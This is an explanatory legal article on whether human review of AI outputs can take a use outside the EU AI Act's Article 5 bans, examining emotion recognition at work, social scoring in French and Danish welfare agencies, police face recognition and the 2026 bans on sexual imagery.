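# Can human review make a prohibited use of AI lawful or acceptable?

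## What does the human-in-the-loop defence claim?

Organisations use the human-in-the-loop defence when critics or regulators accuse them of using artificial intelligence (AI) for something the rules forbid. They reply that a person examines the AI's output, before or after it takes effect, and can overrule it. Engineers and lawyers call this arrangement a human in the loop. Disputes about the defence arise under AI companies' terms of use and under military rules, but they are sharpest in the European Union. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, bans a short list of AI uses and requires human oversight for many others. Organisations can therefore cite the kind of review that the Act requires for some uses as a reason why a ban should not apply to them.

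Suppose a call centre points a webcam at each of its agents. Software rates how angry the agent seems from their face and voice, and alerts a manager when the rating passes a threshold. A worker objects that EU law forbids employers from doing this. The employer replies that the software doesn't punish anyone, because a manager watches the clip behind every alert and decides whether to act on it.

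The call centre is invented, but it closely resembles published examples and a real case. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give nearly the same case as an example of a forbidden practice, and a German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, repeats it in *Prohibited practices*. A Hungarian bank, Budapest Bank, came close to it before the AI Act existed. It ran software every night over its recorded customer calls, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The software guessed each caller's emotional state and ranked callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees then chose from the list whom to ring back. The bank also used the results to rate the work of its call-handling staff, according to the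 law firm CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine*.

So the bank did not act on the ranking without human involvement. The Hungarian data protection authority still found serious breaches of data protection law and fined the bank about 650,000 euros. Having an employee pick names from a list did not fix the bank's failures. It had told callers nothing about the analysis and given them no way to object, and its own assessment rated the processing as high risk but included no real measures to lower the risk.

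### Three claims in one answer

"A manager checks every alert" can support three quite different conclusions, and the call centre's employer has not said which one it wants.

The defence may mean that, as the law is worded, the ban does not apply. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban on reading workers' emotions applies only when four conditions all hold: someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system; the system infers emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice; this happens in a workplace or an educational institution; and no medical or safety reason justifies it. The employer must therefore show that the manager's check removes one of these conditions, or find an exception. The guidelines allow an exception for personal training if the results never reach human resources staff and cannot affect the worker's assessment or promotion, so an employer whose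 managers act on the alerts will struggle to use it.

The employer may instead mean that the check reduces the harm. This is a factual claim, which can be tested by counting how many wrong alerts the manager discards, and how many right ones. The software certainly makes errors. The Act's preamble doubts the science of emotion recognition, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and the same person does so differently from one day to the next. A manager who knows that an agent was squinting into the sun can discard a wrong alert. But the manager is often judging the same face in the same clip, with no better evidence of what the agent felt. Part of the harm also comes before any alert, and reviewing alerts carefully can't remove it. An agent who knows that the camera is scoring her has to manage her expression for the whole shift, whether or not an alert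 goes out.

The employer may instead mean that a person is now accountable for the result. If an agent loses a bonus, an identifiable person made that decision and can explain or reverse it. That accountability is valuable, but a human in the loop may not provide it. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto ask whether a person's mere presence brings accountability or is largely symbolic, with little power to correct anything. The "warm body" is a person whose only function is to be present. For example, a manager who gets two hundred alerts a day and has no authority to ignore them takes the blame for results she did not shape.

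Naming a manager does not shift the legal burden either. The AI Act puts duties on the provider, who develops a system and brings it to market, and on the deployer, who uses it professionally. In the call centre, the deployer is the employer, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out, and the ban applies to the employer from recruitment to dismissal. The fine for a forbidden practice can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

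One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. A conscientious manager might discard half of the false alerts, and the employer could still be breaking the law. A shop that uses AI to detect customers' anger, with nobody checking the results, is outside this particular ban, which protects workers and students, but it may well be doing harm. An organisation that offers good evidence for one claim still needs evidence for the other two, and much of the defence's appeal comes from listeners confusing the three.

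### What the person in the loop does

The employer's sentence is also vague about what the reviewer does. "Human review" can mean at least three different roles, and the same manager could hold any of them.

The reviewer might approve each output, so that an alert enters an agent's file only if she confirms it. She sees every case the software flags, but not those it does not flag. The AI Act contains a strict version of this role for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But this rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

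She might monitor the system as a whole while alerts go into the files automatically. She looks for faults, such as a sudden run of alerts from one badly lit room, and can switch the system off. If she does nothing, every alert is filed. A good monitor may spot a pattern that someone approving alerts one at a time would miss, but no individual agent can be sure that a person considered his case.

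Or she might hear appeals, looking at an alert only if the agent complains, after it has already had its effect. The EU's Digital Services Act gives people this role on online platforms. Software may take down a post by itself, but if the user complains, the platform must involve suitably qualified staff. Writers on Verfassungsblog doubt that this is enough to correct errors or to prevent harm that the removal has already done. In a workplace, an agent also cannot appeal against an anger score if he does not know that it lay behind his poor appraisal.

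The reviewer's role affects each of the three claims. A rule that requires a person to make the decision is hard to satisfy with a monitor, who makes no individual decisions. Even a very good appeals officer will reduce little harm if few people complain. Someone who approves every output is the easiest to hold responsible, but perhaps deserves it least when the volume is high.

### The AI Act in outline

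The AI Act sorts AI systems into four tiers by risk. The top tier covers uses that the EU regards as unacceptable, which Article 5 bans. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine of them, from social scoring to emotion recognition at work. The second tier covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications and AI in robot-assisted surgery, which the Act allows subject to duties. The third tier carries only transparency duties. For example, a chatbot must tell users they are dealing with a machine. The Act sets no rules for the remaining systems.

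The two upper tiers differ in kind as well as in severity. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 5 forbids practices, while the high-risk rules regulate systems. The same software can therefore fall into either tier, depending on how its owner uses it. For example, emotion recognition is banned when used on call-centre agents but is a high-risk system when used on their customers, so an employer might lawfully use it to help agents cope with angry callers. A companion piece on emotion recognition, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, notes that a single installation may pick up both groups at once, and that the Commission says the deployer must make sure it tracks no employees.

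Human oversight belongs to the high-risk tier. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must put the overseer in a position to:

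- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence speaks against it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, also requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

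Schwemer and Koivisto think that Article 14 presumes almost superhuman capacities in the overseer, who must monitor, detect, interpret, intervene and know when to stop. One could also argue from the text that the article demands too little. It obliges the provider to make all this possible, but nobody has to show that the overseer does it. On automation bias, it requires only awareness, which is much less than resistance. An employer who met the article in full would have proved that the manager could overrule the software, but not how often she does so or whether she is right when she does.

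Most of these duties also do not apply yet. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, except for the newest, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, which applies from 2 December 2026 under the amended Act. The high-risk duties were to follow soon after the first bans, but the EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a simplification package known as the Digital Omnibus. Technical standards and the national bodies that are to assess systems were behind schedule, and compliance had proved more burdensome than lawmakers expected. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those used in employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

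A high-risk system already on the market or in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The bans already apply to systems of any age. An employer who responds to a ban by saying that its human oversight follows the AI Act is therefore citing rules that do not yet bind it.

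How courts will treat the defence is uncertain. The Commission's guidelines are the fullest official interpretation of Article 5, and companies and regulators rely heavily on them, but they do not bind courts. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the examples in the guidelines are only indicative, so each case must be assessed separately. Enforcement has provided little guidance so far. National authorities have had the power to enforce the bans since August 2025, but Future of Privacy Forum found, about a year after the bans took effect, that no authority had announced any action under them. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the Act alongside the national authorities in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

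### Two kinds of ban

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, also governs many of these systems. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for instance where national law authorises such decisions, but these come with safeguards such as the right to have a human step in.

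Article 22 is an example of a ban on delegation, a rule that forbids leaving a decision to a machine but allows a person to make it. A lender needs one of the article's exceptions to let software refuse a loan with nobody involved. The lender doesn't need an exception if a loan officer weighs the software's advice against the rest of the file and could grant the loan, even if the officer also refuses it.

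A ban on a practice forbids using AI for it, whoever takes the final decision. For example, the AI Act bans the use of AI to create or expand face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images. A company that uses an AI tool to collect every face it can find online, and builds such a database from them, has broken the ban by the time the database exists. Hiring analysts to confirm each match doesn't undo the breach, because their work starts only after the database has been built.

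The defence fits a ban on delegating decisions to AI, where the remaining dispute is whether the person really decided. The call centre's employer relies on the manager for its defence, and so assumes that the ban on reading workers' emotions is a ban on delegation.

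## Which bans on AI turn on the absence of a human, and which do not?

A simple way to check the employer's assumption is to list everything that must be true for the ban to apply (lawyers call these its elements), then see whether each is still true once a reviewer is added. The ban still applies unless at least one element is no longer true, however careful the reviewer is.

No ban in Article 5 of the EU AI Act makes the absence of human review a condition, though Article 22 of the GDPR in effect does. Only the ban on crime prediction mentions human assessment, and only in an exception. Under the other bans, a reviewer matters only if she prevents another condition of the ban, such as serious harm, from being met.

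The table lists the eight original bans as the European Commission summarises them, followed by the two that began to apply on 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the text of the two new bans, which the Commission counts as one in its list of nine. The last column concerns a reviewer who checks the system's outputs.

| Ban | Elements, besides marketing or using an AI system | What lifts it | Does a reviewer remove an element? |
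|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and deception | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques; they distort behaviour or aim to; significant harm follows or is reasonably likely | No listed exception | Only if she really stops the technique or the harm |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | The system exploits age, disability or a social or economic situation; same distortion and harm | No listed exception | Only if she really stops the exploitation or the harm |
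| Social scoring | A score based on behaviour or personality; it leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context | No listed exception | Possibly, because the treatment comes after the score |
| Crime prediction | A prediction that a person will offend, based solely on profiling or personality traits | Supporting a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime | Possibly, but only on the terms of that exception |
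| Face scraping | Untargeted collection of faces from the internet or CCTV; it creates or expands a face-recognition database | No listed exception | No |
| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions from biometric data; at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons | No |
| Biometric categorisation | Sorting individuals by biometric data; to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets | No |
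| Real-time face recognition by police | Identifying people at a distance, in real time, in a public space, for law enforcement | Three listed purposes, with prior authorisation and other safeguards | No |
| Intimate images without consent | Realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity | The depicted person's explicit consent | Not for the user; she may form part of a provider's safeguards |
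| Child sexual abuse material | Generating or manipulating such material | A "without right" defence in national law, for example for criminal investigations | Not for the user; she may form part of a provider's safeguards |

### Bans that require harm

A human reviewer has the best chance of making a use lawful under the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities, because both require harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the manipulation ban has four conditions. Someone must market, put into service or use an AI system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must impair people's judgement enough that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made, or be meant to do so. Significant harm must follow or be reasonably likely. The Commission also expects a plausible causal link between the technique,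 the behaviour and the harm.

One of the Commission's examples of exploitation is an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products. Suppose a marketing manager must approve every campaign before it runs. If she approves them all, every condition of the ban is still met, and her signature may help to prove that the company acted deliberately. If she rejects every advertisement that could trap a borrower, the ban stops applying because significant harm is no longer likely. A software filter that removed the same advertisements would have the same legal effect.

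A company that relied on a human reviewer would therefore have to show what the reviewer had stopped. Manipulation can fall outside the ban if it is incidental and the company took appropriate steps to prevent and mitigate it. Effective review could be one of those steps, but it has to happen early enough. Another of the Commission's examples is an AI toy that keeps children interested by setting them increasingly risky challenges. Reading the conversations the next morning would be too late to protect a child who had already climbed onto a roof to complete a challenge.

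In these cases a person always makes the final decision, such as the borrower who signs the contract or the child who climbs. The bans exist because the system impairs that person's decision, and a second person deciding freely elsewhere in the company does not undo the impairment.

### When the breach comes before the review

Most of the other bans concern something the software has finished doing by the time anybody looks at the result.

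Suppose an airline's software guesses passengers' religion from their faces, and a member of staff corrects its mistakes. Her corrections make the airline's list of passengers' religions more accurate, but they don't make this use of the software lawful. The software has already sorted each passenger by the time she sees the result, and the ban on biometric categorisation applies whether or not it sorted them correctly.

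The ban on untargeted face scraping works the same way. Someone who tells the tool in advance which individuals to look for may take the scraping outside the ban, because it is then no longer untargeted, but giving that instruction is different from reviewing what the tool collected.

A breach can come even earlier, before the system has produced any output. In *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, the legal scholar García Majado points out that Article 5, despite its title "Prohibited AI practices", bans certain actions, usually three: placing a system on the market (making it available in the EU for the first time), putting it into service (supplying it to a deployer for first use, or for one's own use), and using it.

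Suppose a vendor launches anger-detection software for call-centre staff in March, an employer installs it in June, and a manager checks her first alert in July. The vendor broke the ban in March, when there were no alerts to review, so the manager's review in July is no defence.

This argument from timing is very strong against the vendor, but it does not by itself apply to the employer, who sold nothing. The employer might say that using the software with a manager reviewing its alerts is a different use from using it without one. Whether that works depends on which element of the ban, as worded, happens last, because a reviewer can only prevent what has not happened yet. The emotion ban covers the use of AI to infer emotions, and the software has to infer an emotion before it can send an alert. The ban on social scoring also requires unfavourable treatment, which comes after the score,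 so a reviewer at least has a chance to prevent it.

The argument also does not apply to every vendor. A company that sells emotion software for analysing customers has not necessarily marketed it for use on staff, so the employer may be the first to breach the ban, when it uses the software on its agents. Article 5 bans only the *use* of real-time face recognition by police, so companies may lawfully sell such systems. García Majado finds it unclear why lawmakers were more lenient here than with the other bans.

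She also describes the bans as irrebuttable presumptions. Lawmakers decided in advance that every use of these practices, as the Act defines them, infringes fundamental rights, rather than having someone assess the risk in each case. If that is right, an employer cannot avoid a ban by proving that its manager is conscientious. The description fits the ban on face scraping better than the ban on manipulation, where an authority has to assess the harm in each case before it knows whether the ban applies.

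### The call centre with and without its manager

In the call centre without the manager, the software rates each agent's anger from face and voice, and the rating goes straight into the agent's file. This use meets all four conditions of the ban. The employer is using an AI system, the system infers emotions from biometric data, it does so in a workplace, and the employer wants the ratings to manage performance, which is neither a medical nor a safety reason.

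All four conditions still hold when the manager reviews the alerts. The employer is still using the system, and her review is part of that use. The software has already inferred an emotion before she opens the clip. If she concludes that the agent was only squinting into the sun, the inference was wrong, but the software still made it, and the ban has no exception for mistakes that somebody catches. The agents are still at work. The purpose is also unchanged, because she checks the alerts to manage performance.

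Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, divides the ban slightly differently, but the result is the same. Its *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udleder følelser på arbejdspladser og uddannelsesinstitutioner* derives three conditions from the Act's wording, which does not refer to what anyone later does with the inferred emotion.

The manager's review may even make the employer's position worse. According to the Act's preamble, one reason for the ban is the imbalance of power between employers and workers. The manager is on the stronger side of that imbalance, and the review gives her a labelled clip of an agent's face.

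An Italian case supports the same conclusion. Myndoor, a start-up near Milan, sells a plug-in for Slack and Microsoft Teams that estimates employees' stress from the messages they write. Workers choose whether to switch it on. Their employer can get only a weekly report of combined figures, and only if at least ten workers use the plug-in. Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, still issued a formal warning in its *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026). The authority thought some employers might be able to identify the workers behind the figures, and told Myndoor to prevent employers from accessing the data even indirectly, according to PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup* (2026).

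The decision cites the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition, which the authority interprets as barring employers from receiving information that an AI system has inferred about their own staff. On that reading, managers should not see the alerts at all, even to review them.

However, the authority issued the warning under the GDPR, not the AI Act, and closed its investigation without establishing a violation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian Data Protection Authority closed investigation into Myndoor but issued warning* (2026). It also cited the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition, although Myndoor's software reads typed text. The Commission and the Danish agency both limit that ban to biometric data such as faces and voices, so a court might well hold that it does not cover Myndoor.

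To escape the ban, the employer has to change what the system does or why it is used. It could use the system on customers instead of agents. It could have the system detect tiredness, since Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forbudt brug af AI* explains that physical states such as tiredness and pain are not emotions. Or it could try to show a medical or safety reason for using the system.

The last option is narrow. The Commission's guidelines limit safety to protecting life and health, which excludes preventing theft or fraud, and they also exclude general monitoring of stress at work. An employer whose purpose was to rate performance would not qualify by choosing a doctor as the reviewer. Myndoor stated a medical purpose, "preventive medicine, diagnosis and assistance", but the Italian authority replied that under Italian law an employer cannot pursue this on its own initiative, because it is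 the occupational physician's job.

### Consent and the new bans on sexual images

The two newest bans apply differently to companies that provide AI systems and people who use them. Lawmakers added the bans in 2026 in response to "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic naked one. Many general image generators can produce the same pictures if a user bypasses their safeguards, and a ban on all those generators would have been much too broad. A new paragraph, Article 5(1a), therefore limits both bans.

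A provider breaks these bans in either of two situations. The first is when the system is intended to produce the banned material, as a nudification app is. The second is when the system is not intended to produce it, but the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. These safeguards must reliably prevent the material, and the provider must also correct any misuse that it observes or that others report.

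Human reviewers could matter in the second situation. The preamble to the European Union's amending law lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs, detecting abuse and handling reports. People often help with the last two. But a team that reads complaints corrects misuse only after someone has made the picture, and the provider must also show prevention. Under the preamble, preventive measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A large review team would probably not meet this test without a working filter, though a provider with excellent filters might pass with few reviewers.

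The ban applies to a deployer only if it uses a system *for the purpose of* generating or manipulating the material. Suppose an advertising agency asks an image generator for a beach scene, and it unexpectedly produces a realistic naked picture of a well-known actress. An employee notices and deletes it. The agency has not broken the ban, because the law does not cover accidental output. That would be true even if the employee had not deleted the picture, although her deletion is good evidence of the agency's purpose. If the agency had asked for the naked picture, it would have broken the ban when the system generated it, even if the employee then blocked its publication.

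The explicit consent of the person in the picture lifts the ban on intimate images, if it is freely given, informed and specific to that picture. A human decision can therefore make an otherwise banned use lawful, but only the depicted person can make that decision. A reviewer can check that a consent form is genuine but can't consent on someone else's behalf. A provider whose system is intended for making intimate images must distribute it in a way that allows users to collect and demonstrate consent reliably. The preamble also allows doctors, in exceptional cases, to use such depictions to diagnose and treat a patient who is unable to consent, for example in an emergency.

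The intimate-image ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, so it leaves out cartoons and physically impossible bodies. Changing the background or brightness of an existing intimate picture does not count as manipulation, as long as the edit does not expose more of the body or change the sexual activity shown.

The ban on child sexual abuse material applies regardless of consent. Its exception covers people who have a "without right" defence in national law, which reviewing outputs alone does not provide. The preamble gives the examples of authorities investigating crimes and testers checking whether a system can be made to produce the material.

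These limits still need official interpretation. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes that the Commission's 2025 guidelines do not cover the new bans. The Commission is consulting on separate draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

### Why police need a judge as well as a reviewer

Real-time face recognition by police is the clearest case of an official's decision lifting a ban, but the official is usually a judge and decides before the cameras start comparing faces.

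The ban has exceptions for three police purposes: searching for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; trying to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and looking for suspects of certain serious crimes. Even for these purposes, the country must have passed a law allowing such use, and the police must assess its effect on fundamental rights and register the system. A court or an independent administrative authority must then authorise each use.

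In an emergency the police can start using the system before they have authorisation, but under Article 5(3) they must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results, including any match that an officer had already checked and found to be correct.

Human verification is an additional requirement. Article 5(3) forbids any decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person and is based solely on the system's output. From December 2027, the two-person check on matches will also apply, unless EU or national law exempts the police.

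Suppose the police want to scan a railway station for an abducted child and her kidnapper. Without authorisation or an emergency, they break the ban as soon as scanning begins, even if a trained officer checks every match. If a judge has authorised the scan but nobody checks the matches, the scan itself may be lawful, though detaining a man solely because of a match would be unlawful.

The law requires both people because they protect against different harms. By checking matches, the officer protects someone whom the system has mistaken for the kidnapper. She can't protect the thousands of travellers whose faces the system scanned without finding a match, because she receives no alerts about them. According to the Act's preamble, which García Majado quotes, this kind of scanning can make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from exercising their freedom of assembly. Even if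 the officer checks every match perfectly, reducing that harm requires someone to decide beforehand not to scan, or to scan a smaller area for a shorter time.

The preamble also gives a reason not to rely too much on the officer. Real-time systems have an immediate impact and leave limited opportunity for further checks or corrections. For example, a suspect may be walking towards a train while the officer studies the match. The judge cannot check the matches instead, because there are none yet when the police ask for permission.

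### Fines and enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined anyone under Article 5. The Italian warning to Myndoor carried no fine. National regulators have begun to investigate, though. In Denmark, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in September that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited practices, which covered telemarketing among other industries (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026).

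The newest bans have had little time to work. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

Several web pages describe early fines, but they look unreliable. For example, *First EU AI Act Fines Issued* (2026), a newsletter from Praesum.ai, reports that the Commission imposed fines totalling 18.4 million euros in three cases on 14 February 2026, over missing documentation for high-risk systems. But the duties on such systems still do not apply, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models only began in August 2026. The reported date of the decisions was also a Saturday, and in October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement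 test over lab incidents* (2026) still described a first test of enforcement. Even if the newsletter were right, it would not help to interpret Article 5, since by its own account none of the three cases involved a prohibited practice.

The authority that would act against a breach depends on the system and who uses it. In Denmark, the digital agency oversees the bans on manipulation, exploitation, social scoring, face scraping and emotion recognition, while the data protection authority oversees those on crime prediction and biometric categorisation, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. At EU level, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into very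 large online platforms and search engines. A national authority would normally supervise a call centre that bought its software from an outside vendor.

The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, but for small companies the limit is whichever figure is lower, as Jarovsky explains. A start-up with a turnover of 2 million euros could therefore pay at most 140,000 euros, which may be a weak deterrent for the maker of a profitable nudification app.

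Human review could also affect the size of a fine. Under Article 99 of the Act, authorities must consider, among other things, what organisational measures the company had and what it did to mitigate the harm. A manager who discarded hundreds of false anger alerts might reduce her employer's fine, but the employer would still have to stop using the software.

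## Does a human assessment take social scoring or crime prediction outside the ban?

A human assessment sometimes takes these practices outside the ban, but what the assessor must do differs for each. The AI Act bans social scoring only if the score leads to unfair treatment, so officials can stay outside the ban by deciding on other grounds. The ban on crime prediction covers only predictions based solely on a person's profile. To stay outside it, police need facts about a crime, and under the written exception they need those facts before they use the software.

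### How much the score has to matter

Article 5(1)(c) bans systems that rate people over a period of time only if the score leads to unfavourable treatment. An agency accused of social scoring can reply that a caseworker's judgement, not the score, led to the treatment.

Under paragraphs 160 to 162 of the European Commission's guidelines, the bad treatment must result from the social score, but a plausible link is enough and the score need not be the only cause. A system that is merely capable of producing such treatment also counts, because the ban covers selling as well as using. If a public authority uses AI to rate how trustworthy people are and has officials assess additional facts, the ban can apply only if the score plays a "sufficiently important role" in the final decision. The ban can also apply when another organisation produced the score, a point the Commission supports with the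 EU court's SCHUFA judgment on credit ratings.

The guidelines do not define "sufficiently important", which they apply both to the AI's contribution to the score and to the score's contribution to the decision. An official might correct the AI's rating before it becomes the score, or weigh the finished score against other evidence. Either could reduce the AI's role enough to avoid the ban, but the agency would have to show that it did.

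Paragraph 165 makes the agency's reply harder to defend. Treatment is "unfavourable" if someone fares worse than others because of the score, even if no particular harm follows. The European Commission gives the example of people singled out for additional inspections on suspicion of fraud. Suppose a welfare office's software selects a mother for a fraud check. An inspector visits her, finds nothing wrong and fairly closes the file. She keeps her benefits, but the office has already treated her worse than her neighbour, who got no visit. The human assessment that matters for the ban is therefore the one made when she was selected for the visit, if there was one.

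### Changing only the score

An agency could run an experiment to measure how much its score affects caseworkers' decisions. It would make two copies of each of 1,000 old case files, identical except that one shows a score of 0.9 and the other 0.2. It would then distribute the copies at random, with no caseworker seeing both copies of a file, and ask the caseworkers whether they would open an investigation. If they would open 600 of the high-scoring copies and 150 of the low-scoring ones, the score has raised the rate by 45 percentage points. If they would open 310 and 290, they are hardly using the score.

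Agencies are more likely to cite how many flagged cases their staff reject, but that figure can mislead. In the first of these results, the caseworkers rejected 40% of the high-scoring files and still relied heavily on the score. Comparing real high-scoring and low-scoring claimants can also mislead, because a high-scoring file may contain genuine warning signs that a caseworker would have acted on without the score.

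The agency also has to change the score before the software selects files for caseworkers, or the experiment will miss the score's effect on that selection. Suppose the software mostly sends caseworkers files with high scores. Of 1,000 files with high scores, caseworkers see 900 and investigate 450. If the same files had low scores, caseworkers would see ten and investigate five. They investigate half the files they see in either case, so they can honestly say that the score does not influence them, but a high score still raises the chance of an investigation from 0.5% to 45%.

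Nobody has said how large the difference would have to be. A court might also look beyond the average, since a score that hardly matters for most claimants could matter greatly for one group. An agency could test the score's effect using old files, or by comparing families just above and just below the cut-off, whose circumstances are nearly the same. It could hardly send inspectors to real families because of made-up scores.

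It is reasonable to expect the agency to produce these figures, because under the guidelines the provider and deployer must be able to show the supervising authority that their scoring is legitimate and justified. The European Commission adds that meeting the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, may help keep a scoring system outside the ban. Good oversight is therefore useful evidence, but the Commission does not treat it as an exemption.

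### Denmark's flagged claimants

Denmark's welfare agency, Udbetaling Danmark, uses algorithms to flag the people it considers most likely to commit benefit fraud, so that it can investigate them further (Computer Weekly, *Denmark's AI-powered welfare system fuels mass surveillance*). After investigating the system for more than two years, the human rights organisation Amnesty International warned in *Coded Injustice* (2024) that the system risks discriminating against people with disabilities, people on low incomes, migrants, refugees and marginalised racial groups. In its press release, Amnesty also suggested that the system is social scoring of the kind the AI Act forbids.

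The agency denies this. It argues that its practices have a legal basis and are not social scoring (Hoosen, 2024, *Denmark's AI-Driven Welfare System raises concerns over privacy and discrimination*). It also insists that caseworkers always review flagged cases (Werner, 2024, *Denmark's Automated Welfare System Under Fire for Surveillance and Discrimination*).

Even careful review of every flagged case would not show how much the flag matters, because that depends on how often caseworkers investigate similar people without a flag. If they almost never do, the flag in effect determines who comes under suspicion. The agency's reply would be stronger if caseworkers review the flag before any investigation starts and drop many cases at that point, without contacting the claimant or collecting more data. Those people might then have suffered no unfavourable treatment.

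The agency must also justify the data it uses. One of the European Commission's examples of forbidden scoring is a welfare agency that estimates the probability of fraud by people receiving household allowances. The agency uses information with no apparent relevance to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social platforms. The Commission does not say whether staff review the results. But an agency may use lawfully collected data that is relevant to awarding the benefit, because checking that benefits go to the right people is a legitimate aim.

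Amnesty published its report in November 2024, a few months before the ban began to apply. *How We Did It*, an account of the investigation from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, acknowledges that the Danish authorities disputed specific findings. It is unclear where that dispute stands now.

### France's ranked list

France's national family benefits agency, Cnaf, gives each household that receives benefits a monthly score between 0 and 1, and uses the scores to select people for checks. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations challenged the scoring before France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, in October 2024. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that being unemployed, having a low income and receiving disability benefits all raise the score.

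Cnaf replies that people make the decision. In *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), a press kit on the model it introduced in January 2026, Cnaf says an officer can also consider other information and practical matters, such as how to organise a round of home visits. It adds that fewer than 1% of its 31.5 million checks in 2024 came from the algorithm. But most of the 31.5 million were automatic comparisons of data. Officers carried out 2.5 million checks themselves, on documents or in person, and 6.5% of these, roughly 160,000, came from the algorithm. Neither percentage measures how much the score matters when officers use it.

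A working group of Cnaf's ethics committee warned that a court might treat the selection as an automated decision, even with a person involved, if the score is decisive. The group's minutes, *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (Cnaf, 2025), also contain the best evidence in the agency's favour. Under the previous model, from 2018, officers did not check 37% of the files with scores of 0.9 or more within twelve months. The group took this as a sign that the decision to check is not automatic.

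The 37% does not show that an officer opened those files and saw no reason for a check. Some offices may have run out of time. Some households may also have been too recently checked to be checked again, since Cnaf leaves a minimum interval of 12 or 18 months between two checks on the same household. That rule limits the score's effect, but it isn't an individual human assessment.

According to the same minutes, the officers' software lists files in descending order of score, and officers check nearly all of the top 1%. The great majority of the files they check are in the top 5%, which is about 690,000 of the 13.8 million households. Cnaf gives no exact share. If it was 90% of the 160,000 checks, a household in the top 5% would have had about a one-in-five chance of such a check, and any other household about one in 800.

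Some of that gap would exist without the score, since the model is designed to find files with large overpayments and presumably has some success. But officers can't read 13.8 million files, so they depend on the list to decide where to look. On these figures, the score very probably plays a "sufficiently important role" in who gets checked, even if officers are free to skip any name. Cnaf could test this more directly using its change of models in January 2026, when many households' scores must have changed although their circumstances had not. It could compare how often officers checked those households before and after the change. The comparison would be imperfect because France was also introducing pre-filled income declarations, which change the errors that officers look for.

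The ranking also affects some groups much more than others. Single-parent families made up 49% of the top 1% of the ranking under the 2018 model, although 31% of their files had long-lasting overpayments, against an average of 18%. The working group expected their share of checks to fall to between 40% and 43% if Cnaf checked the top 5% instead of the top 1%. Managers who set the number of checks may therefore have more influence on who is checked than the officers who decide on individual files.

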